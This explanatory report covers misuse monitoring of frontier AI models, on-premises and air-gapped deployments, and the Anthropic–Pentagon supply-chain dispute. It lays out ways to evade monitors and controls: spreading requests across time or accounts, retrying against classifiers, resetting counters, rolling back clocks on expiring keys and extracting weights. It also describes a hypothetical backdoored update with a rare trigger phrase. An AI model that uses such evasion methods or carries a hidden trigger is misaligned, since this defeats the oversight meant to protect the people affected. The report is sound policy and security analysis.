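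This record isn't a good reason to close the account, since about seven in eight users who have it would be innocent. Somebody has to read the conversations or ask the user what they were doing. Anthropic could do this itself under the 30-day rule, but under EFS and PSP it depends on the customer.

The calculation is also too favourable because it assumes that the requests are independent. A security engineer hired to test a company's defences asks many of the same questions as a criminal, so after the first few, the rest add little evidence about which of them is asking. If the 40 requests contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the combined ratio would be about 6 and the probability would stay below 0.1%.

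The result also depends on what the system records. PSP stores exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects. The classifier would probably let all 40 of these requests through, so the system would have to rely on the sample. If it sampled one exchange in ten, it would typically keep four of the 40, with a combined ratio of about 2. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a numerical score for every request, even when it stores no text. Convective's account does not mention such scores, but Gogia made the general point that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

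EFS should do better here because it keeps every exchange, but an attacker could still evade it by spreading requests over a longer period than the records cover. If the attacker spread the 40 requests evenly over 80 days, any 30-day period would contain only about 15 of them. Their combined ratio would be about 15, and the probability of an attack about 0.15%. Anthropic has not said how much of the 30 days its software examines at once. If it examines less than the full 30 days, the attacker could spread the requests over a shorter time.

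An attacker can also spread the requests across customers. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties did something similar by switching between stolen keys. Suppose the attacker sends five of the 40 requests through each of eight companies' accounts. If nobody can combine the companies' logs, the ratio from each log is only 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. The probability in each is then about one in 4,000, and none of the companies would receive an alert.

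In principle, the monitoring software could connect the eight accounts without moving any text between them. Multiplying the eight ratios gives 1,470 again, so the software would only need to pass on its scores. But it would need a way to identify which eight accounts to combine, perhaps by detecting that the requests came from the same internet address or used the same unusual software. Anthropic says that EFS detects attacks across "many sessions and accounts" but doesn't specify whether the accounts can belong to different customers. OpenAI wants to detect people who coordinate across accounts, which raises the same question.

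The 30-day rule had a similar weakness. AWS and Google each kept the records from their own platforms, so an attacker who moved between those platforms and Anthropic's own service would have left part of the evidence with each company.

### Can customers police themselves?

One objection to both systems is that the customer may itself be misusing the model, or may ignore the alerts. Anthropic replies that large companies already monitor their own staff and have reviewers with the necessary training and clearance. This is fairly convincing when the suspect is one employee. A bank's security team can find out whether someone asking about network weaknesses works in security testing, and whether a manager approved the test. Without that knowledge, Anthropic's reviewers might easily misjudge the same conversation.

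The reply is also good when someone has stolen a customer's credentials. The customer wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does, because it may be paying for the thief's requests and its other systems may be at risk. It also knows which requests its own staff sent.

But the customer has less reason to help the thief's other victims. The people whom Anthropic suspects of links to ShinyHunters used a stolen key to attack other organisations. If something similar happened under EFS, the company that owned the key would probably cancel it at once. It might be slower to tell the other organisations, because it would have to admit that it had lost control of its own account. Anthropic could warn victims of the 2025 espionage campaign because it could read the records. Under EFS, it would receive an alert without the conversations and would need the customer's help to identify anyone.

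Alerts also create work for the customer. Help Net Security tells security chiefs that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". If most alerts are false, as in the invented example, an overworked team may start closing them after a quick look. Anthropic's seven-day deadline should make cases harder to ignore, but Anthropic may struggle to tell a careful review from a careless one because it cannot read the conversations. Abdullahi's report does not say what happens to a customer that misses the deadline.

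The arrangement is more complicated when the customer also sells AI services. Snowflake, which manages other companies' data, and Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, both endorsed EFS. If one of Cognition's paying clients misused the model, Cognition's staff would have to investigate that client. Anthropic is working to extend EFS to more services of this kind.

The developer can still suspend an account, because the model runs on its servers or on those of a cloud company with similar powers. EFS also leaves in place the usage policy and the classifiers that check requests as they arrive. A customer could try to disable the newer monitoring by deleting its records, but it would have trouble hiding this, because OpenAI's index should show that a record is missing. Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations without the required retention settings, and could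 presumably also reject requests from a customer whose records became unavailable.

Deciding when to use this power is harder. Cutting off a bank because of an alert with a 13% chance of being right would be reckless. The developer could ask to see the conversations, and most innocent customers would have good reason to cooperate. A refusal would be somewhat suspicious, but less so from a law firm, which might be legally unable to share the conversations.

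As a stronger measure, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have its own staff read it. But OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. This would give a company whose managers had approved the misuse time to stop or move to another model, though an honest company whose employee is misusing the model would probably welcome the help.

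The two developers reduce this last risk mainly by choosing who can use the systems. The criminals and propagandists in Anthropic's September report mostly used stolen keys or fraudulent accounts, and someone who opens thousands of fake accounts is unlikely to pass a review for EFS. The customers who pass are mostly established organisations with a lot to lose. Checking identity is less useful when the customer is a government agency and the developer objects to its official work. Anthropic developed EFS partly with public-sector customers, and a security team at such an agency might review a Safety Case conscientiously and conclude that its colleagues were doing their jobs.

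## Claude and other proprietary models inside customers' data centres

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer keeps the logs, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic or a cloud company operates. AWS AI Factories put the model in the customer's building, where AWS still runs the machines, while in NVIDIA's design the customer runs them.

### The AI Factories offer

Amazon's AI Factories have offered Claude since 2 December 2026. The company promises in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) to run the equipment to the same standards as its own data centres. AWS says only its staff may operate it, though a customer can ask for local staff with a particular nationality or security clearance. The customer can keep the installation to itself or share it with organisations it trusts, such as the agencies in a national AI programme.

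Employees use Claude through Bedrock, which has the same programming interface as in AWS's cloud. They can also set Claude Code or Anthropic's office assistant, Claude Cowork, to use the on-site model.

Customers can get the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's description of the service, that access to the more capable Fable depends on the country. Infobae lists Fable without that condition, so some readers may expect it everywhere. New models arrive when AWS releases them in its ordinary cloud regions, and customers have no say in which models it releases.

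AWS offers OpenAI's models in AI Factories on similar terms. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that the choice of models will vary by geography.

### Who is using it

Reports disagree about whether any customer runs Claude in its own data centre yet. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the Turkish bank Akbank "is using" Claude on its premises for customer support and risk management. Amazon, however, lists Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", and Clubic reports in *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) that Akbank is studying the system closely.

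Amazon's version is more likely to be right. A company launching a product has good reason to mention a customer that is already using it, and Amazon didn't. The timetable also makes Wheatley's version less likely. AWS estimates that an AI Factory takes about three to six months to deploy once the data centre is ready, so a bank that ordered one on the day of the announcement would wait until at least March 2027. Akbank could have started sooner only if it already had an AI Factory, but its executive Gökhan Gökçay spoke of infrastructure that the bank still needed to build.

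A customer can also have an AI Factory without having Claude. AWS is building one for Humain, a Saudi AI company. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, praises the project at length on AWS's product page but doesn't mention Claude. Cornelißen notes that Amazon named no European customer.

### What AWS and Anthropic say they cannot see

The promise of confidentiality depends on Nitro, AWS's combination of chips and low-level software for separating customers' work from the people who run the machines. AWS says its staff have no mechanism for logging in to a Nitro machine, reading its memory or opening a customer's encrypted storage on it. It calls this zero operator access. The newest version, Nitro v7, provides it for Trainium chips and NVIDIA's processors, which do most of the computation when a model runs.

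Anthropic has even less access, because model developers cannot enter Bedrock's accounts. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms this for the cloud version, and Amazon says model developers have no access to customers' content in AI Factories either.

Anthropic loses very little visibility when a customer moves Claude from Bedrock into an AI Factory, because it already could not read the customer's content on Bedrock. It loses much more when a customer moves to an AI Factory from Anthropic's own servers.

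The technology site The Register, quoted by Cornelißen, preferred this arrangement to zero data retention, which it called "a promise rather than a technical barrier". Nitro may well stop a curious or dishonest AWS employee, but the customer still has to trust AWS as a company not to add a way in, because AWS designs the hardware, writes its low-level software and installs updates while the machines are running. Cornelißen looked for an independent audit of the protection and found none.

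The US CLOUD Act can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even when the data is abroad. Cornelißen points out that AWS and Anthropic did not address how the law applies to a machine that AWS says it cannot read. If AWS is right about Nitro, it would have nothing readable to hand over. It is less clear whether a court could make AWS change the software to gain access.

The barrier also protects Anthropic. Claude's weights are now in other companies' buildings, and anyone who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's permission. Amazon says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements. According to Infobae, TechCrunch reported that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has suggested that a customer may hold the weights or take them away when its contract ends.

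### The remaining link to AWS

AWS's private network connects each AI Factory to a parent region, which is a group of AWS data centres in one part of the world. AWS separates the data plane, which carries the work itself, including prompts and responses, from management, which includes setting up machines and deciding who may use them. Management runs through the parent region. The customer's administrators sign in to the ordinary AWS website, where their AI Factory is listed with the region's other data centres.

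The data plane stays in the building unless the customer connects it to something outside, which can easily happen by accident. Suppose Akbank built an assistant that answered questions about loans, and a programmer stored the loan documents in the parent region because the bank already used AWS there. Claude would run in Akbank's building but use documents stored outside it. AWS says Bedrock "can operate within" the factory, which also suggests that keeping everything local is partly up to the customer.

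AWS has not published a list of what it could change or switch off through the link, but its general terms and product descriptions give a fair idea. It can update the machines' low-level software and add new versions of Claude, and presumably withdraw old ones. It can also suspend a Bedrock customer's access to one model or to all of them. AI Factories deliver Claude through Bedrock, so this power probably applies there too.

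It is less clear what would happen if the customer disconnected the cable. According to Cornelißen, neither AWS nor Anthropic describes running an AI Factory offline. Claude might keep answering for some time, because its weights and the chips it runs on are in the building. But the system may need the parent region to check who is making a request, and the customer would probably be unable to maintain equipment that only AWS is allowed to operate.

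Running Fable 5 in Istanbul would have given Akbank no special protection from the US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly all the bank's staff would have been foreign nationals under the order, and AWS, another American company, could probably have withdrawn the model through the link. Akbank would have kept the expensive machines and perhaps an older version of Claude.

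If AWS or Anthropic learned that somebody was using a factory to attack other companies, the link would let AWS stop them without the customer's help. But AWS and Anthropic would have difficulty finding out about the attacks.

### Whether anyone monitors Fable there

Anthropic's 30-day rule for Fable applies on every platform that offers the model, but AWS doesn't mention AI Factories in its documentation on abuse detection. Neither company appears to have disclosed what misuse monitoring, if any, applies to Fable in customers' data centres.

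Under the usual Bedrock rules, AWS keeps the records and its staff may read flagged ones, which AWS openly treats as an exception to zero operator access. These rules would be a poor fit for customers' data centres. According to Business Quarter, Anthropic has confirmed that Claude's inputs and outputs will remain on the premises. Copying a month of Fable's traffic to the parent region would break that promise. Keeping the records on the premises but letting AWS staff open some of them would honour it, but would contradict AWS's claim that "no one, including AWS" can access the customer's sensitive workloads.

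Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) would be the obvious solution, though how it would work with AI Factories is a guess. AI Factories include a version of S3, AWS's storage service, so the records might never have to leave the building. The alerts Anthropic receives contain no conversations and could travel over the management link. Anthropic may instead exempt a few customers it knows well, as it did for eligible customers while it was finishing EFS.

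The 30-day rule does not cover Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, so their case is simpler. Even so, Bedrock normally checks images for child sexual abuse material and lets AWS store, review and report what it finds. AWS has not explained how it would do this on machines whose contents it cannot see.

### When the customer runs the machines

In an AI Factory, the customer and the developer both rely on AWS. NVIDIA's design is for customers who want to run the hardware themselves, or hire a company to do so, without the customer and the developer having to trust each other with their secrets. It relies on confidential computing, which uses processor features to keep data unreadable to whoever operates the machine, even while the data is in use.

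Jaiswal (2026), in *How Can Enterprises Deploy Proprietary AI Models On-Premises Without Exposing Enterprise Data*, describes a commercial version from Fortanix, a company that sells the software for managing the keys. The steps are much the same in both:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer. The decryption key goes to a key authority, which can be the developer's own service or one that another company runs. In the Fortanix version, it stays in a secure device that the customer cannot reach.
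2. The customer's machine starts a software image that the developer has approved. The image contains the operating system, the program that runs the model and any classifiers. It runs as a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with its own protected memory. The machine takes a measurement of the image, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If anyone changes a single line of the software, the fingerprint changes too.
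3. The main processor and the graphics processor produce signed reports, using secret keys that the manufacturers built into the chips. The reports show that the chips are genuine, that their protection is switched on and which measurement they recorded. This is attestation.
4. The key authority checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the developer's list of approved ones. If everything matches, it sends the key to the protected virtual machine. If anything differs, it refuses, and Jaiswal says that nobody can override the refusal.
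5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering requests. The customer's administrators can see that the machine is busy, but they cannot read the weights.

The customer still controls how its staff use the model and can turn the machine off at any time. NVIDIA states that the design cannot stop the operator from cutting the power or blocking the network.

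Jaiswal claims that the protection works both ways and also stops the developer's software from sending the customer's data out. But NVIDIA lists a malicious image from the developer among the dangers that the design does not prevent, and NVIDIA is right. Attestation proves that the machine is running the software the developer approved, so software that secretly copied prompts to the developer would pass every check. A hospital worried about this would have to block the machine's outgoing connections, inspect the code or pay an auditor to inspect it.

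It is hard to tell how many developers use such systems for their best models. Jaiswal's only example is an unnamed company that makes synthetic voices.

### What the developer keeps and what it loses

The most valuable thing the developer keeps is the secrecy of its weights. Secrecy also protects the model's behaviour, because fine-tuning requires a program that can read and change the weights. The customer could not train away Claude's refusals unless the developer had included a fine-tuning program in the approved image.

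The measurement also protects any classifiers in the image and any program there that limits how many requests each user can send. Deleting any of these would change the fingerprint, so the key authority would refuse to release the key and the model would not start.

But a classifier can check only what reaches the virtual machine. The customer writes the software its employees use, so it can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces before sending them to the model, and it can keep trying if an attempt fails.

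Imagine a classifier that stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get a dangerous answer. On its own servers, a developer might notice after a few dozen blocked attempts and close the account. In the customer's building, nobody outside would know. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The real figure would probably be lower, because a classifier that recognises one version of a request tends to recognise similar ones. But a classifier that works well alongside human investigators can be fairly weak without them.

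The developer could add a rule to the approved image that stops the model after, say, 20 blocked requests. That would help against an impatient user, but a determined administrator might restart the machine and restore an old copy of its disk, which would reset the count. To prevent this, the developer would need to keep the count where the administrator could not reset it, such as with the key authority, and the machine would need a connection to it.

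The developer learns little from the key requests. It might learn that an approved image started on a particular type of chip at 3 a.m., and how many such machines the customer has, but not whether the customer was summarising medical records or writing malware.

The developer and the customer could agree to share more information. NVIDIA expects them to settle the permitted network connections and the rules for logging before they start. A developer could ask for the machine to report how many requests it has blocked each time it renews its key, without sending any text. This count would resemble the alerts that OpenAI gets from Private Safety Processing, and the developer could use the attestation to check that the customer had not altered the counting program. The published design doesn't include such reports, and a customer that wanted to run its own machines might well object to them.

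### Why keys are harder to revoke on an air-gapped network

If the machine can reach the key authority, a developer can make each key temporary. For example, the approved software could erase its key after 24 hours and request another. If the developer discovered a serious flaw in the model, it would have the key authority refuse the next request. With requests spread evenly through the day, machines would keep running the model for 12 hours on average and 24 at most. This depends on the software erasing the key, but the developer wrote or approved that software.

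Under this arrangement, a failed network connection could stop the customer's model after a day even if nobody had done anything wrong. Hospitals and banks would probably want longer periods, which would make revocation slower.

A machine on an air-gapped network cannot request a key from outside, so somebody has to install a key authority inside the network, with its own copy of the keys and of the developer's rules. This local authority can still check attestation reports and refuse keys to altered software. But if the developer changes its rules for the model, the local authority will keep applying the old ones until a person carries in the new ones. A customer that wanted to keep the model could refuse to let the new rules in.

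The developer could use keys that expire unless someone brings a renewal. If it renewed them every 90 days, a customer it had decided to cut off could continue for 45 days on average, or 90 at most, compared with hours on a connected machine. Expiry also requires a clock that the customer cannot change. The protected software can count time while it is running, but after a restart it needs an outside source for the date. If it relied on the machine's ordinary clock, an administrator could set the date back and use an expired key indefinitely.

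Engineers can make this harder, for instance with a separate tamper-resistant clock. The larger obstacle may be that customers with air-gapped networks are often the least willing to accept an expiry date. An army is unlikely to want software that stops working because a courier is late. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum showed that the Pentagon took seriously the possibility that a developer could disable its model.

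An air gap also makes it harder to keep the checks up to date. Chip manufacturers sometimes discover that a version of their hardware or its software is no longer secure, and publish lists of what to stop trusting. A key authority on the internet can download the latest list, but somebody has to bring it into an air-gapped network. Until they do, the local authority may release a key to a machine that it should refuse.

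### Weaknesses in the hardware

NVIDIA acknowledges that its design does not protect against physical attacks or side channels. A side channel is indirect evidence of a secret, such as tiny differences in how long a calculation takes. These are common limits of confidential computing, but they matter more here than in a cloud company's data centre because the customer has the machine in its own building and can open it and work on it for months without anyone noticing.

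An attacker who extracted one of the secret keys that chips use for signing could forge a report saying that an ordinary computer was a protected one, and the key authority might then send that computer the key to the weights. A serious bug in the program that runs the model might let an attacker get at the weights from inside the protected memory, where the hardware does nothing to stop them. NVIDIA also warns that an administrator of the attestation or key-release system could be dishonest or hacked.

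If anyone obtained even one readable copy of the weights, expiry dates and refused keys would no longer affect that copy, and the developer would be in much the same position as if it had published the model. How well the design protects a model therefore depends on who the customer is. It should stop a bank employee from copying a model onto a laptop, but a developer would be unwise to rely on it against an intelligence service with plenty of time and its own machine to practise on.

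### Gemini on customers' premises

Google put Gemini, its best-known model, into customers' data centres before Anthropic did the same with Claude. In April 2025, Google announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, its package of hardware and software for use outside Google's data centres, and that NVIDIA's chips would provide confidential computing. Customers can choose a version that stays connected to Google's cloud or one that is air-gapped.

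The connected version raises many of the same issues as an AI Factory. Google designed the air-gapped version never to need a connection to Google or the public internet. The customer, a partner company or Google can supply the operators, but they work on the customer's isolated network. Google cannot remotely monitor traffic, suspend a user or replace a faulty version of Gemini. It has to provide an update and wait for the operators to install it.

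A customer that fears being cut off should therefore prefer air-gapped Gemini to Claude in an AI Factory, all else being equal. A new export order might stop Google from delivering updates, but it would not by itself switch off a running copy unless that copy needed a renewed key. For the same reason, air-gapped Gemini is worse for anyone who wants the developer to be able to stop serious misuse. If the people running the network misuse the model, Google may never find out.

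### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI is testing a system called Private Inference, which would hide content from OpenAI while keeping the model on OpenAI's own servers. It uses the same kind of technology as NVIDIA's design, but the customer needs proof about a machine that the developer runs, rather than the developer needing proof about the customer's machine.

The customer's software would normally request an attestation report, then encrypt the prompt so that only the machine described in the report could decrypt it. As with NVIDIA's design, the report would show which software was running but not whether it was trustworthy. Customers would need to inspect the software or trust someone who had, and check again after updates.

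OpenAI would keep the control that comes with hosting and would still know which account sent each request and how many requests arrived. It could also run classifiers inside the protected machine and release only a category and a severity, as Private Safety Processing does. Investigators would have trouble reconstructing an espionage campaign from such alerts, but they could close the account.

Private Inference might be enough for a law firm that only wants to keep its clients' secrets, and the firm would not have to find room for a data centre. Akbank would still need servers in Turkey, whoever ran them. Private Inference would not help a customer that feared losing access, because OpenAI could cut it off as easily as before.

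## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Anthropic had no more access to Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems than Google has to Gemini on an air-gapped network. The Pentagon nevertheless declared Anthropic a security risk, partly because it believed the company could interfere with Claude during a war. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

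### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

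Anthropic's usage policy for this work had fewer restrictions than its public one. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

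That month, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A senior administration official told Axios that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a software company. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* also reports the official's claim that an Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical conversations.

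Under Secretary Emil Michael later gave the California court a similar account of an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, but did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use before the Pentagon took any action against the company.

Neither version suggests that Anthropic saw the operation in Claude's records. In the official's version, Anthropic had to ask another company whether the military had used Claude, as one would expect of a developer that could not see how its model was being used.

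On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The government later conceded that he had no legal basis for this ban.

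The formal designations, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes. Designations under one of them can be challenged only in the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to fight two cases.

| Date in 2026 | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions the appeals court |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the designation | – |
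| 8 April | – | The court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 3 June | – | The Pentagon reaffirms the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic | – |
| 25 September | – | The court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |
| 18 November | – | The government opposes a rehearing |

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full appeals court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Petitions for rehearing by the full court usually fail. In the meantime, the Washington designation stays in force and bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

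### No kill switch

In April, Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not see or control Claude on the Pentagon's systems, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The most detailed evidence for this is a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the California court drew on heavily.

Ramasamy also explained why Anthropic cannot simply send a patch. A delivered model is static, so it does not learn from its work or degrade over time. Anthropic can change Claude's behaviour only by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the new model reaches users in several steps:

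1. Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model's security. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers.
3. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests, but it does not run or supervise the tests.
4. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model for operational use.

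Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing harmless. But the government was well placed to contradict him, because it controls the systems and told the court that it was auditing its Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government offered no evidence of a back door or any other way in.

The government also changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, a week later, left out this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government was telling the California court that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

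Ramasamy's evidence covers only national-security systems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The government has cited this episode against Anthropic, though nothing before the California court indicated that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

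### The poisoned update

The government's remaining technical argument was that Anthropic might deliver a new model with a hidden flaw. Nobody can read a model's weights and list everything it will do, so the Pentagon might approve a sabotaged version without knowing it.

This is a reasonable concern, because testing is much better at finding some faults than others. Suppose that Anthropic trained a model to refuse one in 20 requests for help with targeting. If the Pentagon tried 100 such requests, and each had an independent 5% chance of a refusal, it would see at least one refusal with a probability of

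1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

Now suppose that a saboteur trained the model to give false answers only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, and that the phrase appeared in one of every million realistic prompts. If the Pentagon tested 10,000 prompts, it would come across the phrase with a probability of only

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The saboteur would choose a phrase that was rare in tests but likely to appear in a war, such as the code name of an operation.

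Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of tasks it intends to use it for, and that the government had not shown why this was inadequate, though she did not find that testing could catch everything. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any AI developer could poison an update, as could many ordinary software suppliers. The government therefore had to explain why Anthropic in particular might do it, and it said that it no longer trusted the company.

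Lin thought the government's conduct did not fit this explanation. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to want more of the company's models.

### Two laws and two answers

The designation that Lin struck down relied on a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that the law targets covert acts and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

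The law in the Washington case is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt or manipulate its use. The result depended largely on the word "manipulate".

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In their view, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, whatever its motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but called the manipulation a "certainty".

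Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being officially labeled a national-security threat. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued Anthropic did meet the definition, which is evidently an error.

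The majority's ruling does not depend on a kill switch. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. It adds that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The government's filings in California confirm that it dropped the claim, and Katsas's summary of his reasons is consistent with the firm's account of the court's reasoning. He cited the restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude, occasions when they had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and the dispute over the overseas operation. He did not list any power to intervene in a running system. The firm's word "push" is a little misleading, since a new model goes into use only if the Pentagon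 approves it.

The majority's reading is broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the companies that might replace Anthropic also manipulate their products in this sense. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* suggests that the law could now reach software companies that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Before the Pentagon can exclude such a company, it must also determine that this is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the court deferred to the Pentagon on that question too, accepting that it could make a clean break with Anthropic instead of examining its uses of Claude one system at a time.

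The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that the government was violating the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because it considered a contract term essential and Anthropic had rejected that term. The court noted that the Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years.

### Control before delivery, through updates and during use

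The dispute is easier to follow if one asks when Anthropic could have exercised control.

Anthropic had a great deal of control over Claude before delivery. It chose the training data and decided what Claude should refuse, and those decisions remained in the weights when the model reached a classified network. Some are specific, such as the refusal to help make biological weapons. Others come from what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a document of general principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. A customer can test for a specific refusal fairly easily, but it is harder to predict how a model will apply general principles to a situation nobody foresaw.

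Anthropic had some influence through updates, but it needed the Pentagon's cooperation. If it had decided in March to stop Claude from helping to select targets, it could have added a classifier within days for models running on its own servers. On the Pentagon's network, it would have had to train and deliver a new model, and the testers would probably have noticed the refusals and rejected it, leaving the old model in use.

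Anthropic could also have withheld all new models. The deployed models would have kept working, but the lack of new ones would have mattered more each month as Claude Gov fell behind other models. The official who spoke to Axios admitted that the military would have difficulty replacing Claude quickly, because other developers were "just behind" in specialised government uses. A customer that depends on one developer's next model may give that developer's wishes some weight, even if the developer cannot control the model already in use.

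Over the running model, Anthropic had no control. Michael's original memorandum was mostly about this period, when a sudden change could have cost lives.

These distinctions also help to reconcile two seemingly contradictory statements. Lin wrote that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy through technology. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defence system relying on Claude might therefore fail to respond when needed. Lin was describing a model that Anthropic had already delivered, while Katsas was describing what Anthropic might build into one.

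Both can be right, though training would be a clumsy way to enforce the ban on mass surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to match two lists of phone numbers. The request could be part of a search for one foreign spy or of a programme to track a whole city, and Claude may be unable to tell which. Anthropic could train the model to refuse all such requests, but that would block a lot of legitimate intelligence work, and if it trained the model to ask about the purpose instead, the analyst could lie.

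### Enforcing a rule that the developer cannot check

Anthropic's two bans therefore depended mainly on a contract, but violating them would breach that contract whether or not Anthropic found out. The companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's policy, so they were also bound by it.

People often keep such promises even when no one is watching. Military lawyers review plans, contractors worry about losing business, and officials may not want to explain a breach to Congress. The Pentagon spent months trying to remove the bans, which suggests that it did not feel free to ignore them.

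If someone broke the rules, Anthropic would first have to find out. It might learn from a newspaper, a whistleblower or a partner, and the reported conversation with Palantir would have been an attempt to learn from a partner. A better source might be the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor records. A contract could require an inspector with a security clearance to review the scores and report to Anthropic whether the customer had kept to the terms.

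Anthropic could then complain, end the agreement, refuse to supply new models or sue. None of these would stop the copy already running. Expiring decryption keys could stop it, if the Pentagon accepted them. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because the government might refuse to reveal evidence about a secret operation, and Anthropic would struggle to put a price on its own loss if the people harmed were those under surveillance. Those people would generally have no right to sue under a contract they weren't party to.

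The restriction is therefore much weaker than a technical block, but considerably better than nothing. It probably works best against uses that many people would have to know about. A programme of mass surveillance would involve lawyers, engineers and contractors, any of whom might object. A single officer who briefly misused Claude would be much harder to catch.

### The case against vendor restrictions

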